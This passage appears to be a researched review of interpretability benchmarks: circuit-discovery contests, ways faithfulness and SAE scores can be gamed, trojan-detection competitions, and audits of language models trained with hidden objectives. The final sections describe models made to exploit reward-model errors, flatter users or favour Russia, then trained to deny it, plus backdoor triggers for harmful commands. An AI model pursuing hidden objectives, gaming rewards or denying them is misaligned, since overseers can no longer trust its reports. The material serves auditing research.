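- Nikankin's team improved the step from scores to circuit. They recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive scores and filled the rest by size of score. They also used integer linear programming, which searches for the best overall selection, instead of adding connections greedily.
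- Brunello's team scored entire paths from the model's input to its output, on the grounds that blocking one connection disturbs every path that runs through it.

The first two teams both entered circuits for three pairs of model and task. EAP with integrated gradients is the baseline:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, CPR | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
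| Mondorf's hybrid, CPR | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin's team, CPR | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Baseline, CMD | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mondorf's hybrid, CMD | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nikankin's team, CMD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The hybrid had the higher CPR each time, and the circuits from Nikankin's team had the lower CMD on both name tasks. Arad and colleagues say there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used. They suspect that dropping the inconsistent connections made the team's circuits behave more like the full model.

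Arad and colleagues also describe the gains as notable, which seems generous for CMD. Entries covered nine of the 11 model-task pairs. They beat the best listed baseline on CPR in five of those nine, but on CMD in only three, by 0.01 each time. Even these small differences are uncertain, because the entries and the baseline may have been tested on different questions. Arad and colleagues label the whole table as private test scores, but the baseline's figures match those that MIB's creators published for the public test. In one case, Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, the entry from Nikankin's team did much worse than the baselines, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for the best baseline.

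A contest on GPT-2 alone would have made the path method look excellent. On the name task, the method had a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2, but a CPR of 0.35 and a CMD of 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far from a random ranking.

The results table has many gaps. Mondorf's and Brunello's teams each entered for three of the 11 pairs, and Nikankin's for nine. Nobody entered for Llama-3.1 on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, and nobody submitted a circuit for the InterpBench network, so no entry has a score against a known answer. Arad and colleagues think the gaps may reflect limited memory, running time or access to graphics processors before the deadline. They did not measure how much computing each method needed, so a small gain may have required much more computing.

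One team, Hirlimann's, entered the causal variable track, submitting two extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network with a nonlinear step during training so that the featurizer can pick up combinations of features that a rotation would miss. The other adds only a simple nonlinear function. On Llama-3.1 and the RAVEL questions, the simpler version raised accuracy in the best layer from 83% to 89% for a city's continent, from 64% to 79% for its country and from 70% to 79% for its language. On the carried digit, it did no better than DAS. On Llama-3.1's multiple-choice questions, the neural network version raised accuracy for the position of the right answer from 91% to 94%, but with 50 test questions the standard error is about 4 points. The team entered nothing for Gemma-2.

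A flexible featurizer might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. For example, it could calculate the carry from the two numbers, and the swap would succeed even if the model never used a carry. Arad and colleagues warn about this and ask for further checks. The simpler version scored about as well as the more flexible one, which suggests that flexibility alone doesn't explain the gains, although this comparison isn't a direct test.

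Fewer than four of the groups were independent. Mondorf's and Hirlimann's papers share eight of their nine authors. Two members of Nikankin's team, Arad and Belinkov, also organised the contest. Nothing suggests that the team used the private questions, and a program did the scoring. Still, the contest lacked the neutral referee that the speech tests had. It also had too few entrants to show whether a leaderboard makes interpretability researchers build on each other's results, as speech researchers did.

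The leaderboard stayed open after the contest. The code page of mib-bench's *leaderboard* lists it as running and records several repairs, including a fix for a problem with AI2 Reasoning Challenge submissions and a correction of inconsistent names for causal variables. In their report on the contest, Arad and colleagues invite further entries in both tracks.

### What the private test hides

The private test hides the prompts but not the models or tasks, so it protects against circuits that fit only particular sentences. It does not protect against methods that suit these four models, or against circuits adapted from published work, which is a risk with any public model.

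The choice of tasks allows a partial check for hill-climbing, which means adjusting methods little by little until the scores on familiar tasks improve. Mueller and colleagues included the name task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because they had not. If researchers have been hill-climbing, their methods should do worse on the unfamiliar tasks, and the published scores fit this pattern. Among the original benchmark's methods that Arad and colleagues list, the lowest CMD for each pair of model and task is between 0.00 and 0.03 on the two familiar tasks and between 0.04 and 0.18 on the other two. But the unfamiliar tasks may be harder to explain, particularly the science questions, which require knowledge as well as picking a letter. They will also become familiar now that all four tasks are on a public leaderboard.

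MIB's organisers can't use new, private networks for the final scoring under the present rules, because a list of important connections in GPT-2 is useless for any other model. They would need the program that produced the list and enough computing power to run it on the new networks. In the causal variable track, the organisers do ask for code for unusual types of featurizer, but that code only has to save and load a featurizer the entrant has already trained.

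## How a score can rise without a better explanation

Keeping the test sentences secret doesn't help when the score measures the wrong thing. Researchers have found this problem in several of the scores that interpretability relies on most, including faithfulness.

### A higher score for the same explanation

One common kind of explanation highlights the words in a text that mattered most to a model's decision. Researchers test the highlights by deleting words and watching the model's confidence. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its chosen label for the full text x, let e be the highlighted words alone, and let x∖e be the text without them. With the signs chosen so that higher is better, the two standard scores are

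comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Suppose a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.3, which suggests that the highlighted words mattered.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a way to raise both scores while keeping the same predictions and the same highlights. Their trick depends on the fact that a text with words missing looks odd. They trained a second classifier to tell complete texts from fragments, and put it in front of the original model:

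1. If the text is complete, the original model answers as usual.
2. If the text contains only the words highlighted for some label, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in that label.
3. If the highlighted words are missing, it reports 0% confidence in that label.

In the example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest value possible when the model starts at 70%. The two scores together can't exceed 1. For film reviews, Hsia and colleagues report these results:

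| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Both scores added, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18, 0.89 | 0.07, 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | 0.18, 0.74 |
| LIME, which observes the effect of deleting words | 0.38, 0.82 | 0.37, 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.05, 0.77 |

Random highlighting with the wrapper beat every real method without it. Several rows in the published tables, including the one for random highlighting, repeat exactly from one dataset to another, which suggests copying errors. But on a reading-comprehension dataset with no repeated rows, random highlighting with the wrapper still totalled 0.47, while the best method without it totalled 0.11. On that dataset, the wrapper sometimes misclassified a complete text as a fragment, and the model's own performance fell by up to about one point.

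A company that reports scores for its own model could use this trick, but entrants can't when the organisers supply the model, as they do in MIB. Hsia and colleagues also beat a newer test that scores highlighted words with a separate model, the judge, instead of the original one. The judge is trained on texts with random gaps and predicts the label from the highlighted words. The test is meant to catch explanations that only encode the answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues encoded the answer by highlighting the words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the model had predicted. The judge predicted 83.7% of the labels correctly from ten such words and 92.4% from 100, compared with 92.5% for the model on full reviews. They counted a drop of more than 10% as detection,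 so the highlights passed, although they contained no information about how the model had reached its decision. Keeping the judge secret would not have helped much, because the researchers also passed with 50 words or more when they trained their own copies of it and chose words by majority vote among the copies.

They don't regard raising a score within the rules as cheating, since that is what a benchmark is for. They object that raising these scores took no real advances like the ones computer vision needed to lower the error rate on ImageNet.

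### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Faithfulness works on the same principle as the word-deletion scores, but the researcher disables parts of the model instead of parts of the text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in how to do this, including whether to disable whole components or single connections, what to replace the missing activations with, and whether to do it at every word. The seven earlier studies it reviews each used a different combination.

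They then retested the published GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Ablating connections instead of components raised that figure substantially, and ablating at every word position lowered it. The same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations of methods and below 0% under others. The combination that best matched the discoverers' claims about the circuit gave a median well over 100%.

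The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points in one sentence and 1 point in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study compared averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures when they averaged percentages.

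On single sentences, a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most such extremes are harmless. The score divides by the size of the model's own preference, so it explodes when the model hardly has one, however good the circuit is. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran into this when they looked for the circuit behind the answer to a single exam question. In one case the model's preference for the right answer was −0.04, the altered prompt gave −0.16, and the circuit gave 0.10. The usual formula puts the circuit's faithfulness at about 2.2. They replaced it with

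1 − min(|m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(∅)|, 1)

where m(N), m(C) and m(∅) are the preferences of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit. This stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, so the circuit in the example gets 0. A few freak sentences can no longer dominate an average, though the formula also gives 0 to every circuit that misses by more than a certain amount, whether it does nothing or does the opposite of what the model does.

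The choice of ablation can change the answer key as well as the score. In Tracr's compiled network for finding the fraction of "x" symbols, the program uses one connection only for the symbols' positions. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input does no harm, because the positions are the same, so the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the positions and breaks the program, so the connection looks essential. An earlier study defined its answer key by setting activations to zero but tested search methods that swapped in activations from other inputs, and all the methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues matched the key's ablation to the methods', adapted two of the methods to rank connections, and found that all three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Organisers who plant a circuit therefore have to announce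 which ablation defines it, or they may mark down entrants for finding the circuit that a different ablation defines.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

A score that shifts with the settings could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly under fixed settings. Geng and colleagues checked this with pairs of equal-sized circuits, so that neither could score higher just by keeping more of the model. They ran four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, four with published circuits and ten from InterpBench, and cut every result to the size of the known circuit. They used 100 prompts to measure faithfulness, meaning how close the circuit's answer probabilities were to the full model's. They used another 100 to measure behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness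 scored worse on behaviour.

The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the four tasks with published circuits, for each way of replacing the activations outside the circuit during the faithfulness test.

| Search method | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
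| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

With zeros, the score was of little use for choosing between these circuits, given that a coin toss would misrank half of the untied pairs. With activations from another prompt, it usually ranked pairs correctly, and most of its mistakes were small. The average loss in the misranked pairs was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. On a test of 100 prompts, one point is a single prompt, so a new test might well reverse many of these rankings.

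Some mistakes were much larger. Geng and colleagues also made pairs of circuits without search, by swapping components in and out of the known circuits. On the four tasks with published circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under the gentlest ablation led to a loss of at least five points. Under zero ablation, on a task about comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

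The behaviour test always used activations from another prompt, even when the faithfulness test used averages or zeros. The two tests therefore gave the circuit different tasks in the last two columns, and Miller and colleagues would predict part of the disagreement there. In the first column, both tests used activations from another prompt, but part of the gap may come from comparing probabilities with answers. A small shift in probability can change the answer when the decision is close, and a large shift may not change it when the decision isn't close.

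Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement signals. The components that stay in the circuit still receive signals from those outside it, and when those signals are replaced, the remaining components may behave in ways they never would in the intact model. To test this, the researchers took 100 pairs that were ranked in the wrong order on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's signals. In 96 of them, a restoration corrected the order on both sets. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore normal input to about 5% of the eligible components. The search allowed up to 50 random attempts per pair, so luck may account for some of the corrections. The restored signals may also have given the circuit information it couldn't have computed by itself, so the researchers offer the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a new way to score circuits. They also acknowledge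 that better behaviour doesn't prove that a circuit is the model's real mechanism.

### Sparse autoencoders and their usual scores

Developers of SAEs have mostly competed on two numbers: how few dictionary entries are active at once and how well the SAE rebuilds the original activations. Both can improve while the dictionary gets worse. Suppose an SAE has entries for "mammal" and "pig", and a text about pigs should activate both. The SAE can activate one fewer entry if "mammal" comes to mean "mammal, unless it's a pig" and the "pig" entry also includes the information that pigs are mammals. The rebuilt activations are just as accurate, but anyone who trusts the label "mammal" will overlook pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. An entry for words beginning with S, for example, can fire on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

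For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka design came out slightly behind on the two usual numbers, reconstruction and sparsity. But within the normal range of sparsity, it led on five of the eight measures, including absorption and the ability to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language. Its lead grew with the size of the dictionary. A leaderboard based on the two usual numbers would have steered researchers away from this design. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient.

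The newer measures have problems too. Chanin, who was on the SAEBench team, later recommended dropping two of the five that had favoured the Matryoshka design. One is the score for removing misleading associations, which had ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 trained ones. The other disables the entries most closely tied to one profession and checks whether this hurts a classifier for that profession more than classifiers for others. With 50 or more entries disabled, this score fell during training for every SAE Chanin tried, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. The remaining evidence for the Matryoshka design is the other three measures and its good results with planted features.

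Chanin also tested whether the measures could separate similar SAEs, as a leaderboard would have to. He trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of the 34 measures distinguished the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On about ten others, a different variant scored highest in each of the three training runs. A version of concept probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five performed best, so organisers can reduce the noise by testing on more concepts, at least for this kind of measure.

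Comparing SAEs only with each other can also hide that a simpler method beats them all. Karvonen and colleagues say that other methods outperform SAEs on several of their tasks. Chanin cites *AxBench* (2025), which compared ways of steering a model's output and found that SAEs did worse than both putting the request in the prompt and a method based on the difference between two average activations. In another study he cites, ordinary classifiers trained on raw activations beat classifiers trained on SAE entries, even when data was scarce or labels were unreliable.

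Chanin reports that Korznikov and colleagues found random features matched trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on automatic labelling, concept probing and causal editing. If features that weren't learned can get the same score, a good score is not evidence that a trained SAE has learned something. A related test is to apply an interpretability method to a network with random weights. This network has no learned behaviour to explain, so if the method's explanations are as convincing as those it gives for a trained network, they must depend on something other than learned behaviour.

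### Random circuits of the same size

The simplest of several proposed defences for circuits is to check whether a random circuit of the same size would have done as well. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built this comparison into a software library called CircuitKIT. On the name task in Gemma-2, their circuit had a perfect faithfulness score of 1.00 under patching, but did only 1.2 times as well as random circuits. In Llama-3.2, the circuit also scored 1.00, but did 7.2 times as well as random ones. Both circuits were large, with the Llama one keeping 371 of the model's 528 components, so their high scores were less impressive than they looked.

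The same reasoning applies to stability, which the library measures by repeating the search on new samples of data and comparing the circuits found. In Llama, repeated searches shared 83% of the components that appeared in either of two circuits. By the same measure, two random selections of 70% of the components would share 54% (0.49/0.91), so the circuits were more stable than chance, but by less than the raw figure suggests. A stable circuit may also apply to only some ways of phrasing the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with almost no overlap. A hidden test that put new words into the same sentence patterns would not reveal this.

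A random baseline would have exposed the wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues, if the random highlights had been given a wrapper too. On film reviews, the random highlights totalled 0.77, in the middle of the range for the real methods. The baseline would not have revealed the errors in the study by Geng and colleagues, where both circuits in a pair were the same size and both could have been far better than random.

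### Checks on an agent that searches for circuits

The risk of gaming grows when a program learns to search by maximising a score. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by cutting connections. After each cut, the agent's reward was the change in

w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of connections left, K the number at the start, f the circuit's faithfulness and τ a target. The weights w and λ make cutting worthwhile until faithfulness drops below the target, when the penalty takes over. Since the agent might have found circuits that pleased the formula and explained nothing, Khadka ran three checks on the results for seven behaviours that had played no part in training:

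- Necessity: does the behaviour disappear when the circuit is removed from the full model? It did in every case, with faithfulness falling to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- Specificity: does a random circuit of the same size fail? It always did, with a score of 0.00.
- Agreement with earlier work: does the circuit contain the components that people had identified by hand? Six behaviours had published components, and the agent's circuits included most or all of them, such as 11 of 12 for matching verbs to subjects.

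These results rule out the worst case, in which the agent exploits the reward with connections that have no role in the behaviour, but the agent could still have padded a good circuit with useless connections. For choosing "he" or "she", its circuit had 628 connections and passed every check, while ACDC found one with 67 connections and a faithfulness of 0.94. Padding doesn't stop a good circuit from passing the necessity check, which even the full model would pass. It also can't reduce the number of published components the circuit includes, and Khadka counted only those, not how much else the circuit contained.

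The necessity check can also reject a correct circuit if the model has a backup. In the XOR network described earlier, P and Q form a perfect circuit, but removing them changes nothing because R and S take over.

Beating a random circuit shows little when the circuit is small, since a random few per cent of GPT-2's connections is unlikely to do anything useful. Khadka therefore added a harder comparison. The agent had started not from the whole model but from the 3,000 connections, out of about 32,000, that EAP with integrated gradients ranked highest, and those were already at least 92% faithful for the new behaviours. The ranking alone might have explained the agent's results, so Khadka compared each of its circuits with the same number of connections from the top of the ranking. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours. An organiser could require a similar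 comparison for every entry, testing it against the best low-compute method at the same size as well as against a random circuit.

### Several scores at once

Seth and colleagues recommend reporting several checks because no single one catches every problem. Their library has six: patching, ablation, stability, robustness to reworded prompts, comparison with baselines, and transfer to a related task. They ran six search methods on GPT-2's name task. In the table, patching replaces activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt, and ablation sets them to zero. The last column shows how many of the published circuit's 15 attention heads were among each method's 15 top-ranked components.

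| Search method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP, which uses a curved path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit, which learns a mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T, which uses no gradients | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T has the best ablation score, but its circuit contains none of the published heads. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs. A reader who saw only the first two columns would miss this difference, and one who saw only the last would conclude that CD-T had failed. The table doesn't show which circuit is right, since a model may have several valid circuits for one task. ACDC did poorly partly because the researchers forced all methods to return circuits of a fixed size, whereas ACDC normally chooses its own.

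Disagreement between two scores can be a useful warning. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes a small Qwen model refuse harmful requests. Under patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests, and it beat random circuits by a factor of 1.7. But when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the score was −2.61, which means the model leaned towards complying. Seth and colleagues report negative scores unchanged so that readers can see such results. The bounded formula proposed by Wu and Barez would have given 0, which would have hidden the lean towards complying.

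Several faithfulness scores can agree and still favour the worse circuit. Geng and colleagues tried three faithfulness formulas on the circuits their search methods found for the four published tasks. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, about 8%, all three formulas ranked the circuit with the worse behaviour higher. All three used the same runs of the same altered model, so any distortion caused by the replacements affected them all. A second score adds protection only to the extent that it can fail for different reasons.

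Good scores also don't show that a circuit will be useful. Seth and colleagues used ten ranking methods, some based on circuits and some not, to choose which 30% of a Llama model to delete, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. The higher a method's faithfulness under patching, the less accuracy the model tended to keep, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The model kept 57% of its original accuracy with EAP with integrated gradients, barely more than the 52% it kept when parts were deleted at random, and 99% with IBCircuit. When they reduced the numerical precision of weights instead of deleting them, faithfulness under ablation predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.73. When they retrained only part of the model, choosing the parts by circuit worked no better on average than choosing them at random. The pruning result comes from one model, one task and one run, and Seth and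 colleagues note that the relationship changes sign between tasks.

An organiser who publishes six scores still has to turn them into a ranking, and entrants will then optimise for whatever combination decides the winner. Even MIB's two circuit scores, CPR and CMD, favoured different teams. Seth and colleagues suggest testing the intended use directly. A contest could do this by choosing one practical task, such as pruning a model or finding a behaviour deliberately hidden in it, and scoring entrants on how well they do it.

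## Contests to find backdoors, hidden behaviours and unsound reasoning

The early contests to find hidden behaviours used trojans, also called backdoors. A trojan is a flaw that an attacker trains into a network. The network behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose.

### Trojans in an image network

Stephen Casper, who had set the two puzzles described earlier, ran a larger contest for the SaTML 2024 conference on trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, which was to help ordinary people find trojans in an image classifier. The network had 12 published trojans of three kinds. Four responded to a small patch. For example, the network labelled photographs "bullfrog" 96% of the time when they had a smiley emoji pasted in. Four responded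 to a style, such as the texture of elephant skin, which made the network label the image "ice cream". The other four responded to an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made it label the image "cicada", though only 31% of the time.

Entrants supplied ten machine-made images or captions for each trojan. The organisers showed these to 100 workers, who tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The best method from an earlier study by Casper's group had reached 49%, and the contest offered $4,000 to the best entry that beat it, according to MIT CSAIL's contest page, *Challenges and Prizes*. Four teams made successful entries, and Yun's team set a new record. It trained an image generator to draw patches that pushed the network towards the wrong answer, and penalised patches that looked like the wrong answer itself.

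The main task had no held-out test. Entrants knew all 12 triggers, so they could have adjusted a method until a fork appeared in the pictures. The organisers asked for code that reproduced the images, but this doesn't reveal how many versions an entrant tried. A second task dealt with the problem. The network also had four secret trojans, each with an everyday object as its trigger, and entrants could make one guess at each. These were the guesses:

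| Entrant | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so two entrants found all four. Some wrong guesses are also informative. The potted plant made the network answer "punching bag", and Nguyen guessed boxing gloves, which one would expect to see near a punching bag. Nguyen's method had probably picked up an ordinary association that the network learned from its training photographs.

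Both entrants with a perfect score had compared the trojaned network with a normal one. Nicolson listed the concepts that affected the trojaned network's answer more than the normal network's, which removes ordinary associations like boxing gloves. An auditor who has only the suspect network can't do this. No method reliably revealed the style trojans, and Casper and colleagues aren't sure whether the methods are at fault or such triggers are too hard for people to recognise.

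### Triggers that worked but were never planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 moved the problem to language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the abstract on the conference's website, describes its aim as improving methods for detecting hidden functionality. The organisers trained 1,000 trojans into Pythia models, which had 1.4 billion parameters in one track and 6.9 billion in the other. Each trojan linked a trigger, usually an innocent-looking sentence, to a harmful target, such as a command that would tamper with a computer's system files. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Entrants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the trojans were added. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

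In the *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, the organisers guarded well against overfitting. According to the contest page on CodaLab (2023), entrants could make five submissions a day on a development model. For the final ranking, which carried a $30,000 reward, they got a new model and five submissions in total.

The trouble was in the score, which had two parts. For attack success, the scorer ran the model on the entrant's triggers and measured how closely the output matched the target. For recall, it measured how closely the entrant's triggers matched the planted ones:

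recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} max_{x∈X} BLEU(x, y)

Here Y is the set of planted triggers for a target, and X is the set the entrant submitted. BLEU, a score from machine translation, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. The final score was the average of attack success and recall, with recall averaged over the targets.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give both parts for several methods. Each method searches for a string of words that makes the model produce the target. The last column is the average of the other two.

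| Method | Recall | Attack success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.08 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.09 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.22 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.58 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target, but hardly ever with the planted trigger. Nearly all of its final score came from triggers that nobody had planted. Sentences picked at random from similar text have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because they happen to share a few words with the planted triggers. Using 0.14 as the baseline, the winner got about 3% of the way from random guessing to perfect recall.

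Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team came first in the track for the smaller model and second in the other, confirm this from the entrants' side in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They write that no team identified the intended triggers, although the top teams reliably produced the targets. They explain that their search made small changes to a sentence and kept those that made the target more likely, so it would stop at a planted trigger if no small change worked better. This was true of only 5.5% of the planted triggers in the development version of the smaller model and about a third in the final version. The organisers had evidently planted the second set more carefully, but the search could still move from most of those triggers to something that worked better.

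This is the same difficulty the XOR network raised for circuits. The answer key listed ten triggers per target, but the model had a great many others. Whether those should count depends on what the contest is for. A company that wants to know if a model can be made to write a destructive command should care about every trigger that works. If the question is what an attacker did to the model, an accidental trigger is a wrong answer. It isn't evidence of an attack either, because the same search method can force chosen text out of models that nobody has tampered with. Straznickas and colleagues used it for that in another part of the contest.

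Because the score averaged recall and attack success, entrants could work on one and neglect the other. Most participants had attack success close to 100%, so differences at the top were small and could depend on details. Straznickas's team measured 100% on its own computers but got 97% and 98% on the leaderboards because of a rounding problem. Entrants also fitted their output to the scoring rule. Recall counts only the closest match for each planted trigger, so varied guesses do better than similar ones, and one team removed near-duplicates before choosing the 20 triggers it submitted for each target. Ranking entries on recall alone, and publishing the score for random sentences alongside, would have been a better test of whether anyone could recover planted triggers.

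The contest did improve the search methods. Straznickas and colleagues tuned GCG to cut the time to force a given output from 120 seconds to 17, and they did better still by concentrating on the word the model was least likely to produce. But this is progress in attacking models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the contest, concludes that the low recall casts doubt on such methods for auditing. It also suggests that the gap between the two scores will grow with model size, since a larger model has more room for triggers that look like normal behaviour. The contest's two model sizes are too few to test this hypothesis.

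### Asking only whether a trojan is there

Straznickas and colleagues thought detecting that someone had corrupted a model would be much easier than recovering the exact trigger. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on detection in a programme called TrojAI. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST, which had scored the speech recognition tests, hosted a public leaderboard. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language models and game-playing agents.

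Even this question was hard to score cleanly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false positives as a major issue throughout. A network that often mistakes one traffic sign for another looks much like a network with a trojan, so some detectors were finding badly trained networks instead of trojans. The organisers responded by making all the networks as accurate as they could and trying to make them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an ordinary network.

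Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it, was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights were faster and did best on small models. Neither approach transferred easily from images to text, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each kind of model. Reese and colleagues also admit that they involved fewer outside researchers than they had hoped, even with public data and an open leaderboard.

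### A blind audit

A developer checking a new model before release faces a vaguer problem than the entrants in these contests, because there may be no trigger and nobody supplies a list of the harmful outputs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an exercise closer to this situation, which they staged at the AI company Anthropic. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained.

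The hidden objective concerned reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The group first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, including fake news stories and research abstracts, describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The group then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors, and it began to exploit the other five as well. This was good evidence that the model had a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. The group also trained it not to admit this.

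Three teams could use the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies. After a period of open investigation, every team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause. The group that had trained the model graded the reports.

The three teams with full access succeeded and the fourth failed. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, says that finding the documents about reward models was the key step for all three. After that they could read the list of errors or ask the model for it. The fastest team's work took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which SAE features activated, and found one that was also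 active on the incriminating documents.

An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same documents from the same sentence, so this result was less of a success for interpretability than it first seemed. The SAE did have an advantage in explaining why the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Searching the data for the text of such a recipe found only more recipes, but the features active as the model wrote one included some about reward models. Switching those features on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared, so they were part of the cause.

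We can't tell from the game how much access to the weights helped, because the team without the weights also lacked the data, and the data seems to have mattered most. Marks and colleagues warn against ranking methods by the teams' results, since there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience. A blind game is also hard to repeat, because once the teams know the answer, the organisers need either a new model or new people.

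### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each audit afresh. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into separate copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

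The researchers planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. Many of the models would then admit to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to deny it. The milder form of this training used only examples of good denials, while the stronger form, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models. In their blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the denial training and on about 2% after KTO.

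The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and in most tests it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it must name ten possible hidden behaviours. A second language model judges whether any of the ten matches the real one. Each tool gets 16 runs on each target model, or 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent could use | Success |
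|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
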